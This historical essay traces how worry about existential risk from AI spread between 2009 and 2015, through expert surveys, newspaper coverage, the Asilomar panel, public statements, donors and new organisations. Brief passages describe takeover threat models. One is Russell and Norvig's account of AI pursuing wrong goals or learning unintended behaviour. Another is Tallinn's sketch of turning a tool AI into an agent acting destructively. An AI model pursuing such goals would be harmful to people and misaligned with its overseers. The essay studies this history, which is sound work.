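During 2011 and 2012, a LessWrong user, Alexander Kruel, emailed researchers a list of questions and asked permission to publish their replies. Among other things, he asked by what year they would give human-level machine intelligence a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing, assuming no catastrophe halted progress. In *Survey*, he invited LessWrong users to answer the same questions, because he thought this was only fair if he was going to discuss the researchers' answers in public.

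Interviews like these can show why someone is or isn't worried, which a percentage can't. Karnofsky had been wondering about this when he assumed that experts had good objections they weren't bothering to state. But the replies can't show how common a view was, because Kruel picked the experts and they decided whether to reply. He also aimed both to measure and to raise academics' awareness of the risk, and an expert who learned about the argument from his email was no longer a good guide to what other researchers knew.

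### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out the best-known survey of the period between November 2012 and May 2013, more than a year before *Superintelligence* appeared. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have put some people off.

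Müller and Bostrom sent the questionnaire to four groups, whose answers differed considerably:

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Average chance of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| People at two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
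| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| **All** | **170 of 549** | **31%** | **2040** | **18%** |

For the last question, people had to assume that such machines would exist one day and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave 52% to the two good outcomes and 31% to the two bad ones.

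The overall 18% depends heavily on who replied. More than two-thirds of the replies came from the conferences, which Müller had organised or which he and Bostrom had helped to host. People who travel to a conference on artificial general intelligence are likely to think it is possible and important. Among the 55 replies from the Greek association and the most-cited authors, the average chance of catastrophe was about 7%. Scott Alexander drew the same distinction years later in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, giving figures of about 20% for people in philosophy and other speculative fields and about 7% for ordinary technical researchers.

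The 7% figure is an average of individual estimates, so a few very worried people could have raised it a lot. It doesn't show that the typical leading researcher saw a 7% chance of catastrophe. If three of the 29 most-cited authors had answered 75% and the other 26 had answered zero, the average would still have been about 8%.

The people who didn't reply are a bigger problem. The AI sceptic Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part. He told Müller and Bostrom that even writing such a questionnaire was "biased" and "a waste of time". If many other sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey overstated the field's optimism about AI's progress, and perhaps its worry about AI's effects.

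Müller and Bostrom tried to check whether sceptics had been less likely to reply. They picked 28 people who had not replied, 11 from the 2011 conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Only three did. Those three expected high-level machine intelligence somewhat earlier than the average for their groups, so their answers did not suggest that the survey had missed sceptics. But three people are too few to represent the 379 who had not replied, and anyone who felt as strongly as Dreyfus would probably have ignored the second request too.

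The survey also tested Bostrom's claim that superintelligence might quickly follow human-level AI. Respondents gave a median chance of 10% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching the human level, and the most-cited authors gave 5%. For within thirty years, the whole sample gave 75% and the most-cited authors gave 50%. Most respondents therefore thought superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI, but doubted it would come as quickly as Bostrom feared.

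Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to measure opinion and weren't offering a reliable forecast. They still argued that the results were reason enough to study the risks. Their argument assumes that the experts know something about the question, even if the 18% is inaccurate. But researchers who are good at building current systems may have no special skill at predicting machines that don't yet exist.

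The survey is more useful as a record of what researchers thought before the publicity of 2014. At least some prominent researchers already considered a catastrophe possible, so Bostrom's book and Musk's warnings can't have been the only sources of their concern. The survey also helped spread the idea. The invitation to the most-cited authors named Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and said he would use the results in it. Researchers who had never heard of him would have learned from the invitation that someone at Oxford was writing about the dangers.

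Surveys of AI researchers have since become much larger. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its survey reports that thousands of people took part and that at least 95% of them answered a question about human extinction. A survey with 2,778 participants led to headlines in January 2024 about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* responded with much the same complaint as Dreyfus's, that the survey may have been biased.

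## What newspaper coverage shows, 2009 to January 2015

Most people who heard about the danger in these years never filled in a survey about it or visited LessWrong. They are more likely to have come across it in the news. Old newspapers are easy to search, so researchers can measure how often journalists wrote about AI, and in what tone, even for years without surveys. This coverage is only indirect evidence of what readers believed.

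### Thirty years of the New York Times

The most useful count for this period comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They collected every article that the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

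Three online workers read each paragraph, for 15 cents a reading. They rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and ticked which of eight hopes and seven concerns it expressed. One concern was "loss of control", with Skynet from the *Terminator* films as an example. A singularity that harms humanity was a separate concern, so neither category corresponds exactly to existential risk.

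The share of articles mentioning AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995, and began to rise steeply in late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both became much more common after 2009. But among articles about AI, the share expressing a fear of losing control grew to more than three times its 1980s level.

The fear's share of AI articles could triple without changing the overall mood of the coverage because it was so small. The researchers found only 231 mentions of the fear in thirty years, or about eight a year. But readers' exposure to it probably more than tripled, because AI articles were also becoming more common. If AI's share of the newspaper doubled while the fear's share of AI articles tripled, readers would have come across the fear six times as often.

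The labels are not very reliable. Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of the three workers must tick a concern before it counted. To compare the options, they read every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked for military uses of AI and judged which ones expressed that concern.

| Workers who had to tick the concern | Labels that were correct | Real cases that the rule kept |
|---|---|---|
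| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

The 100% in the first row is true by definition, because they didn't look for cases that all three workers had missed. They chose the one-worker rule because some concerns were already rare and a stricter rule would have left even fewer cases. If the labels for loss of control are as accurate as those for military uses, about 44 of the 231 are wrong. The loss-of-control labels may well be less accurate, because a killer drone is easier to recognise than a loss of control.

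I would trust the direction of the trend more than its size. Errors spread evenly over thirty years would not create a rise, but the 1980s can't have supplied many of the 231 mentions, so a few wrong labels in that decade could make a tripling look like a doubling or a quadrupling. An article also counted if a single paragraph had the label, which gave longer articles about AI more chances to be counted.

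The *Times* is also only one newspaper. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers 12,385 articles about AI's harms, of which 366 came from the *Times*, less than half as many as from Forbes. To check whether their result held elsewhere, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their labelled paragraphs and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Fear of losing control rose there too, so the trend was probably not limited to the *Times*, though Reddit users aren't typical of the public either.

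Fast and Horvitz call the cause of the rise in AI coverage "unclear", but note that the rise followed a revival of deep learning and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, in California. They don't mention LessWrong, which opened in the same year. The site seems an unlikely cause, because its first survey drew only 166 responses and its founder feared AI, while the coverage that grew was mostly hopeful.

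The count also cannot separate the effects of Bostrom's book, Musk's warnings and Hawking's interview, because it groups articles by year and all three came in 2014. Finding out what prompted each story requires checking the original documents.

### The Asilomar study

Horvitz had organised the Asilomar meeting. In 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, he commissioned a study of AI's long-term future. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Thomas Dietterich, who later answered Edge's question, and Oren Etzioni, who later argued with Russell and Dafoe. Most of them met in February 2009. They chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering.

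Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel felt "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. One group suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were, but some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely so that they could work out how likely one was. The panel also supported research on checking how complex systems would behave. Much of the rest of the report is about nearer-term problems, such as privacy, criminals using AI, and who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm.

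IJCAI's conference programme, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), shows that members were due to present the study to other AI researchers on 15 July. Ten days later, The New York Times reported on it to the public under a more alarming headline, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). According to the article, the researchers "generally discounted" the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences. They were more concerned about lost jobs, robots that could kill on their own, and criminals using software to imitate a human voice. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University said the meeting had made him want to speak out, especially about the collection of personal data.

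At least one member, David McAllester, took the larger idea more seriously. According to the blog Computational Complexity, he thought machines would definitely outthink people eventually and could do so within a couple of decades.

There is no documented link between the study and LessWrong or Bostrom. The *Times* reporter traced the idea to Good and Vinge, and mentioned that Joy and Kurzweil had taken it up. Horvitz and Selman referred to Kurzweil, novels and films. Horvitz did tell the newspaper that he felt a need to respond to "the rising voice of the technorati". He may have had the Singularity Institute partly in mind, since it held public conferences on the subject, but he didn't name it.

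The story also complicates the newspaper count, because it is both a possible cause of the trend and part of it. Fast and Horvitz quoted a sentence from near its start as an example of the fear of losing control. Horvitz had also organised the meeting the story describes.

About five years later, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the 2009 warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist, but that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds. His main explanation was that machines were finally beginning to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning programs that assumed somebody would supply this kind of information, and now they could connect those programs to the world. If he was right, technical progress did more to change opinion within the field than any book or blog.

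Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the origins of that long-running Stanford project to the Asilomar panel. AI researchers therefore had their own tradition of discussing the field's long-term effects, independent of the rationalist community.

### Russell's textbook and his change of mind

Stuart Russell, who was not on the Asilomar panel, had raised the question years before it met. He and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their AI textbook, in 1995, with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" They pointed to possible good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion.

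The third edition, which Russell dates to 2010, was much more specific. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reports that the textbook devotes a paragraph or two to each of five risks, including unemployment and misuse, and three and a half pages to a sixth, that the success of AI might mean the end of the human race.

Russell and Norvig describe three ways in which AI might be more dangerous than ordinary software:

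- It could misjudge the situation. A missile-defence system might detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions.
- It could have the wrong goal. A machine told to minimise human suffering might kill everyone, because people find ways to suffer even in paradise.
- It could learn to behave in ways nobody intended. They consider this the most serious possibility, and introduce it with Good's passage about the intelligence explosion.

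They also explain why giving a machine good values once and for all might not work. A very powerful AI built in 1800 and given the morals of that time would now be fighting to restore slavery. But a machine that could revise its values might notice that people excuse killing insects because insect brains are primitive, and use the same reasoning to justify killing people.

In this passage Russell and Norvig cite Omohundro and Yudkowsky. The work they cite by Yudkowsky is a 2008 chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited, not a LessWrong post. MIRI says that 1,200 universities used the textbook, so students could come across Friendly AI without having heard of LessWrong. The term appears as early as the first chapter, according to a LessWrong post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*. The citation doesn't show that Yudkowsky persuaded either Russell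 or Norvig, and Norvig was still sceptical when he answered Edge's question in 2015.

In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book about controlling AI, Russell recalls that in 2010 the people worried about superhuman AI were "mostly outsiders". By 2013 he was convinced that the issue was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He gives no single cause for this change. That year he organised a panel on AI's effects at a major conference, and Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's institute was one of the speakers. Russell was therefore in contact with Bostrom's colleagues before *Superintelligence* appeared, though this doesn't show who influenced whom.

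In November 2013 he tried out his ideas on the public for the first time, before an audience of mostly retired people at an art gallery in south London. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including the end of ageing and a visit from a superior alien civilisation, and argued that superintelligent AI would be the biggest. He said that people would panic if they learned that the aliens would arrive in thirty to fifty years, yet they were hardly reacting to the prospect of superintelligent machines.

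### The public statements of 2014

A film prompted Russell's first widely read warning. In April 2014 an American radio network asked him to discuss *Transcendence*, in which anti-AI activists shoot a Berkeley AI researcher played by Johnny Depp. Russell, who taught at Berkeley, hadn't seen the film, so he went to watch it at a cinema in Boston.

On 19 April the Huffington Post published an article by Russell, Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek about the film. The Independent's version, *Stephen Hawking*, gave Hawking's name the most prominence. But some of the best-known lines had come from Russell's gallery talk, including the warning that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. The four also returned to the aliens, asking whether people would just tell them to call when they got here if they sent word that they would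 arrive in a few decades.

The article is short, and its authors wrote little about why a machine's goals might go wrong. They argued that no law of physics prevents machines from surpassing the human brain, and cited Good and Vinge on what might follow. They complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the problem except four specialist nonprofits: Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute.

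The authors therefore knew of both Bostrom's institute and Yudkowsky's. Future of Humanity Institute staff announced that the article had cited their work, though it only included the institute in that list. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell also all sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board, as Moss (2014) pointed out in a notice on the Cambridge philosophy faculty's website. *Cosmic Quest*, Naff's interview with Tegmark, credits Tegmark with rallying the others. None of this shows a direct link to LessWrong, and the article came out more than two months before *Superintelligence*.

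Musk's link to Bostrom is much clearer. In early August 2014, a month after the book's British publication, he recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The tweet shows what he was reading that summer, but not what first worried him. Bostrom had thanked Musk in the acknowledgements, so the two had evidently already been in contact. In October, Musk called AI the "biggest existential threat". Bostrom had given "existential" a technical meaning, but people also use "existential threat" loosely for many kinds of danger, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of Bostrom's influence.

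Hawking's BBC interview in December began with a question about the equipment he used to speak. He had motor neurone disease, and his new software learned from his earlier writing to predict his next word (World Economic Forum, 2014). In his answer, reproduced by Imperial College London, he said that primitive AI had been very useful, but that full AI could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

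This is Good's intelligence explosion, an idea Hawking had also endorsed in April. The quoted remarks don't mention Bostrom or his book, so the interview isn't evidence that Hawking had read it by then, though he may have.

Journalists sometimes oversimplified why prominent people were speaking about AI risk. Scientific American said Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates were all responding to an initiative by Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark did bring many of these people together, but Musk's August post was about Bostrom's book, and Hawking was answering a question about his speech software.

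### The open letter of January 2015

Tegmark's institute had a much clearer role in the open letter that followed. According to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015), Russell drafted the letter and was the first to sign it. Thousands of others also signed, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

The letter called for more research to make increasingly capable AI "robust and beneficial", and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A researcher could agree with this without believing that AI might cause human extinction or that superintelligence was coming soon. The signatures are therefore good evidence that safety research had become respectable, but not of how many signatories shared Bostrom's fears.

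The letter drew on both traditions. It referred to the Asilomar panel as an earlier effort of the same kind, and the research agenda published with it cited Bostrom's book and technical papers from MIRI. Neither document shows that the signatories became interested in the subject through LessWrong.

By the spring of 2015, journalists could assume that readers had heard the warnings. Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, quotes Russell's remark that the news had been "full of dire warnings" from Hawking, Musk and Gates. When John Markoff reported the Asilomar story in 2009, he needed to explain to *Times* readers who Good and Vinge were. He returned to the subject in May 2015 with *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015), which mentioned Hawking, Musk and Gates in its opening paragraph.

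### Later counts

Researchers have since studied much larger collections of AI news, but they have usually counted risks of every kind together. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) summarises two studies that overlap with these years. One found that business and technology were the main subjects of AI coverage in five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018. The other found that most AI reporting by several news organisations from 1956 to 2018 was positive. Both fit what Fast and Horvitz found in the *Times*.

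For a more recent period, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of AI articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT appeared. This measure includes words such as "risk" and "harm" in any context, so it could count articles about biased hiring software as well as articles about extinction.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) counts existential risk separately. The subject appeared most often in right-leaning outlets, but in only 9.1% of their articles. About half of the articles in the whole sample dealt with risks to society. The extinction argument was therefore still a minority subject in the news a decade after Hawking's interview, although it had become far better known.

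*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) still describes large-scale research on how people discuss AI as relatively limited. No study of this kind seems to have counted stories about human extinction from AI year by year between 2009 and 2015. Extending such a count to the present by searching for "superintelligence" would now be harder, because a September 2026 executive order told US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). The order did not change the legal definition of AI, so Bostrom's term now also covers ordinary tools such as office chatbots.

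## Who said they were persuaded, and where the money went

Newspaper archives show when the public began to read about AI risk, but only the people involved can say what persuaded them, and most did so years later. Their accounts are easiest to trust when supported by an email or interview from the time. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who became one of the cause's main donors, left both later accounts and records from the time.

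### Jaan Tallinn's year of reading

Tallinn, a founding engineer of the internet calling service Skype, sold his shares after eBay bought the company in 2005. According to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a winter 2018 profile in Popular Science, he was looking for something new to do in 2007 when he came across "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky's 1996 essay predicting a singularity by 2021. Tallinn wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's other writing, sort it by date and format it for his phone, then spent most of a year reading it. He then emailed Yudkowsky, and the two talked for four hours in a bakery café near San Francisco. Afterwards Tallinn gave the Singularity Institute $5,000.

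Tallinn himself says on Edge that he read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, when a lawsuit over Skype's technology kept him from his usual work. According to the profile, Yudkowsky had written more than 1,000 articles and posts by the time Tallinn discovered him. That fits 2009 better than 2007, because Yudkowsky started posting daily only in August 2007 and would have added about 150 posts by the end of that year. Tallinn may have read the first essay in 2007 and most of the others later. In both accounts, he met Yudkowsky in about 2009, five years before Bostrom's book.

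At EA Global (2018), a conference for effective altruists, Tallinn said the idea that had persuaded him most was that a machine could keep improving itself. He knew that Good had proposed it in 1965, but he had read it in Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias.

*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) supports much of this. Holden Karnofsky was trying to decide what he thought of the Singularity Institute, and he phoned Tallinn on 10 May 2011 to ask about it. The document contains an edited transcript of the call and the emails they exchanged over the next month. Tallinn said the institute had been the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who is looking for a cure.

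Both men edited the transcript, and Karnofsky noticed that Tallinn's version left out a remark about preventing a takeoff too fast for people to react. Tallinn said he had only tried to be more precise. The emails are a better record of what each man thought, because each was answering what the other had just written.

Most of the emails are about tool AI, which Karnofsky made part of his published critique a year later. He sketched such a program in a few lines of code, and Tallinn replied that anybody could turn it into an agent by adding a short loop that repeatedly queries the program for an action and carries it out. In Tallinn's example, the loop queries the program for the data to send over the internet that would remove the most oxygen from the atmosphere.

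Tallinn also expected that the program's owner would soon ask it how to improve its own code. Karnofsky thought a ruthless owner would ask for superweapons first. He doubted that the program could easily improve itself, because evolution had needed millions of years of trial and error to produce the human ability to predict things. Tallinn decided this was the key to their disagreement. He didn't see how a machine could be clever enough to invent any weapon and cure any disease, but not to rewrite its own program.

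They did not resolve the question, but Karnofsky told Tallinn that he would change his mind if he saw a good enough argument on the substance or "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I". In 2016 he said he had changed his mind largely because of how outside experts had responded, and the email shows that he did not invent this reason afterwards.

The emails also show that at least one donor was using ideas from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* three years before it was published. In May 2011 Tallinn borrowed a classification from what he called Bostrom's "upcoming book". It divided advanced AI into oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out requests; and sovereigns, which act in the world with an open-ended mandate.

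Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and was not convinced. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei said there might be no bomb, or it might look so unlike what people expected that their attempts to defuse it would set it off. He thought the terms "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" were so vague that they would probably not apply to what actually happened. He also wondered whether a company such as Google or Facebook would soon change how people thought about intelligent systems. Tallinn thought this was unlikely, except perhaps at Google.

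Few people who doubted the argument left such a clear record of their reasons. Amodei later founded a company that presents itself as focused on safety, so a person could reject the institute's description of the danger and still end up working on it.

### Researchers who worried and researchers who changed the subject

Shane Legg answered Alexander Kruel's emailed questions in 2011, the year after he co-founded DeepMind. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He said the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5% or might be 50%, and that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate.

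Legg disagreed with some of the institute's views. He expected a team of people, not the machine, to do the initial work of improving a human-level AI well beyond human ability. He thought that theories about safety would be very shaky until researchers understood how such a machine would work, which was close to Karnofsky's objection. He wanted more people to know about the risk, but feared that once mainstream researchers became alarmed, companies and governments might panic and start an arms race.

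Legg doesn't explain in the interview how he first came to worry. He had finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008 and won a $10,000 Singularity Institute prize, so he and the institute knew of each other, but he may have reached his conclusions largely through his own research. The interview is most valuable as evidence because Legg gave it before Google bought his company and before the publicity of 2014.

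By January 2015, Legg, Hassabis and Suleyman had written an answer to Edge's question that treated fear of AI as exaggerated. Google owned DeepMind by then. Legg may have changed his mind, or compromised with his co-authors. But the founder of an AI company can also have a business reason to sound calmer in public than in private. People who later build a reputation on AI safety also have a reason to say they were worried from the start.

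Stuart Russell's account of becoming convinced between 2010 and 2013 is easier to check, since he organised a panel and gave a public talk on the subject in 2013. Even so, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who had followed the subject closely at the time, once implied in an essay that Russell had started speaking out after *Superintelligence* was published. He then looked into it and corrected himself. Witnesses who were less interested have probably made similar mistakes and never noticed them.

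Krueger says he entered the field because deep learning was taking off, then realised that hardly anyone in it was thinking about extinction. He was encouraged when Russell spoke out, but many people around him dismissed Russell as a specialist in an older kind of AI. By about 2016 researchers had become more polite. When Krueger told people at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that this was cool and describe their own work on computer vision.

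These people had heard the argument and were not much interested. They had no reason to write an essay about it, and we know about them only because Krueger wrote one. A collection of personal accounts comes mostly from people who changed their lives in response to the argument, so it makes the argument look more persuasive than it was.

### Musk, Altman and the court exhibits

Elon Musk helped found the AI company OpenAI in 2015 and sued it in 2024 for abandoning its original mission. Fortune (2026) reports that when he testified on 28 April 2026, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all". He traced OpenAI's origin to an argument with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who had called him a "specieist" for caring more about humans than about intelligent machines. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Musk also said that he had warned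 President Obama in 2015 and had talked about AI safety to "anyone and everyone" until his brother told him it was a buzzkill.

Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the argument with Page to 2013, while The New York Times put it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. The later date would undermine Musk's story. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation. By the end of June they had agreed on the outline of a laboratory, so an insult in July could not have given them the idea. If the argument happened in 2013, Musk could be right, but the evidence would still be people's memories of a conversation.

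The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes many of the emails that followed. In June 2015 Altman proposed a team of seven to ten people and wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November Musk wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "action should follow belief". The emails are good evidence that both men said much the same in private as in public, because neither was preparing for a trial in 2015.

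In the emails, Musk and Altman mostly discussed money, control and recruitment, so what they had already published is better evidence of what had persuaded them. Musk recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014, and Altman recommended it on his blog in February 2015. Altman's post doesn't show whether he was worried before he read the book.

One exhibit does connect the founders of AI companies with rationalist writing. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis emailed Musk to object that Musk, Altman and others were presenting open-source AI as the safe approach. Hassabis called this dangerous and linked to a post on Slate Star Codex. The Verge doesn't name the post, but it was probably *Should AI Be Open?*, which Scott Alexander had published the month before. Musk forwarded the email to Altman and Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder. So the heads of two leading AI laboratories had received one of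 Alexander's essays, though a year after the events of 2014. Hassabis seems to have cited it to support an opinion, so the email isn't evidence that Alexander had persuaded him.

Musk had an obvious reason to emphasise his early concern, because his case depended on the claim that he had set up OpenAI for the public good. ABC News reports that the judge was somewhat sceptical, and pointed out to the lawyers that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described. The jury rejected his lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict concerned his legal claims and isn't evidence of when he began to worry about AI.

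The lawyers also chose exhibits to argue over what OpenAI had promised and had little need to prove what its founders were reading in 2012, so a lack of earlier documents is weak evidence that the founders had no earlier interest. Close dates can also suggest a connection that may not exist. Musk signed an agreement to set up a charitable account in July 2014, the month *Superintelligence* came out in Britain, but The Verge's description of the agreement doesn't connect it with AI.

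### The size of the gifts

Popular Science gives figures for several of the best-known donations:

| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel's foundation | MIRI | $1.6 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | MIRI | More than $600,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Future of Humanity Institute | More than $310,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Nearly $200,000 to start it in 2012 |
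| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million in 2015 |

The gifts from Thiel and Tallinn total about $2.7 million. Musk gave nearly four times as much in a single donation. The difference at the time was larger, because the totals for MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute include money given up to 2018.

Smaller donors also mattered. Respondents to Alexander's 2014 survey reported giving a total of about $518,000 to MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, not far below what Tallinn had given MIRI by 2018. However, a few large donors probably supplied most of the survey total.

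Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011 that the institute seemed to have enough money for its current work, and that it needed to find a way to expand the research. He also valued the Singularity Summit, the institute's public conference, as a place to spread ideas. In December 2012, shortly before it became MIRI, the institute sold the Summit, along with its own name, to Singularity University, a company that runs courses on new technology. It had given up its best-known public event well over a year before the wave of publicity in 2014, so its own promotional spending is unlikely to have caused that wave.

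### How a large funder ranked AI in June 2014

GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014) shows how funders with far more money saw the subject. GiveWell and its partner, the foundation Good Ventures, were choosing which catastrophic risks to work on. They asked how much harm each risk could do, how many other funders were already involved, and whether a donor could accomplish anything.

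The staff member who wrote the post ranked biosecurity first, research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example to counteract global warming) second, and AI third. The writer wasn't confident that AI deserved its place, and expected it to receive less money than the other two if GiveWell supported it at all. Most academic AI researchers did not seem to consider powerful autonomous machines a substantial risk, and the writer would normally have deferred to them. But no credible group of researchers had published a rigorous explanation of why they were unconcerned. The writer suggested that GiveWell might pay for one, even if the majority turned out to be right.

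Karnofsky added a note saying he found AI considerably more promising. He wanted to know whether researchers were doing so little because they had good reason to think nothing was needed yet, or because they had neglected a real problem. He guessed they had neglected it.

GiveWell published the post by 26 June, at least a week before *Superintelligence* went on sale. Karnofsky's note shows that he was already leaning towards the cause, so the response to the book must have strengthened that leaning. The post also mentions MIRI and Stuart Russell together as thinking there was important work to do, and says that the topic was attracting "some highly credentialed people". Russell's reputation was evidently helping the cause before Bostrom's book had any public success.

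The same post helps explain why Musk's donation had such an effect. GiveWell estimated that American philanthropists spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. It knew of no other global catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions. About seven months later, Musk gave $10 million for work on AI alone.

### Three new organisations

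Some of this money went to organisations founded between 2012 and 2014 by people who were already in contact with one another. Of these, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was the closest to LessWrong. Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012 as an offshoot of the Singularity Institute. Tallinn paid for some Estonian students to attend its workshops. CFAR also taught classes for the Thiel Fellowship, Thiel's programme for young people. It announced only in 2016 that it would concentrate on people trying to reduce existential risk from AI.

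The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) brought in people with much more academic standing. Tallinn founded it in 2012 with the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price and the cosmologist Martin Rees, and it launched publicly the next year. Rees had been writing about catastrophic risks for a decade, so his interest in the subject didn't come from LessWrong. The centre also studied climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons. Tallinn told Popular Science that these were "really just gateway drugs", meaning that they might attract people who would then start to worry about AI.

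Price came to the subject through Tallinn. At EA Global, Tallinn recalled an article in which Price said he had heard the arguments many times without taking them seriously, but changed his mind when he met someone known for practical work in software who believed them.

In 2014 Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark led. The institute was less than a year old when it held the Puerto Rico conference, published its open letter and received Musk's $10 million. On Edge, Tallinn says he started by giving money, then moved on to introducing people from different organisations and encouraging them to coordinate. In 2011 he could name only two to five research groups that took safety seriously, depending on how he counted, and by 2018 he was supporting eleven organisations.

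### Whether the money followed the argument

On one view, a few rich men made an obscure idea prominent. Price's account supports this, since he had already heard the argument and took it seriously because of who was making it. Tallinn similarly says that he restated Yudkowsky's arguments in his own words and used his reputation from Skype to get people to listen. Donors also paid the salaries of people who wrote papers and organised conferences, which gave the subject a place in universities that blog posts could not have given it.

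The other view is that the donors, like any other reader, were persuaded before they gave. The dates support this for Tallinn, who read Yudkowsky's published essays and then gave the institute $5,000. Musk likewise recommended *Superintelligence* five months before his large donation. He announced that donation after the Puerto Rico conference, so it doesn't explain why researchers had agreed to attend, unless some of them knew about it beforehand.

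Karnofsky observed in 2012 that Thiel did not seem to share the institute's beliefs about AI. The $1.6 million from Thiel's foundation is therefore poor evidence that the institute's argument had persuaded him, though it helped pay for the institute to make that argument.

The two views therefore describe different people. Yudkowsky's writing persuaded Tallinn, and Tallinn's standing then persuaded Price. Dated records can establish the order of events in cases like these. They show that donors didn't create the argument, because Good and others had published most of it decades earlier, but they can't show how far it would have spread without donors' money.

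The closest thing to a comparison is Good's call in 1970 for an association to study the dangers of intelligent machines. Thirty years passed before Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded one. But computers in 1970 were so limited that a rich donor might not have made much difference.

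## How historians and social scientists explain the movement

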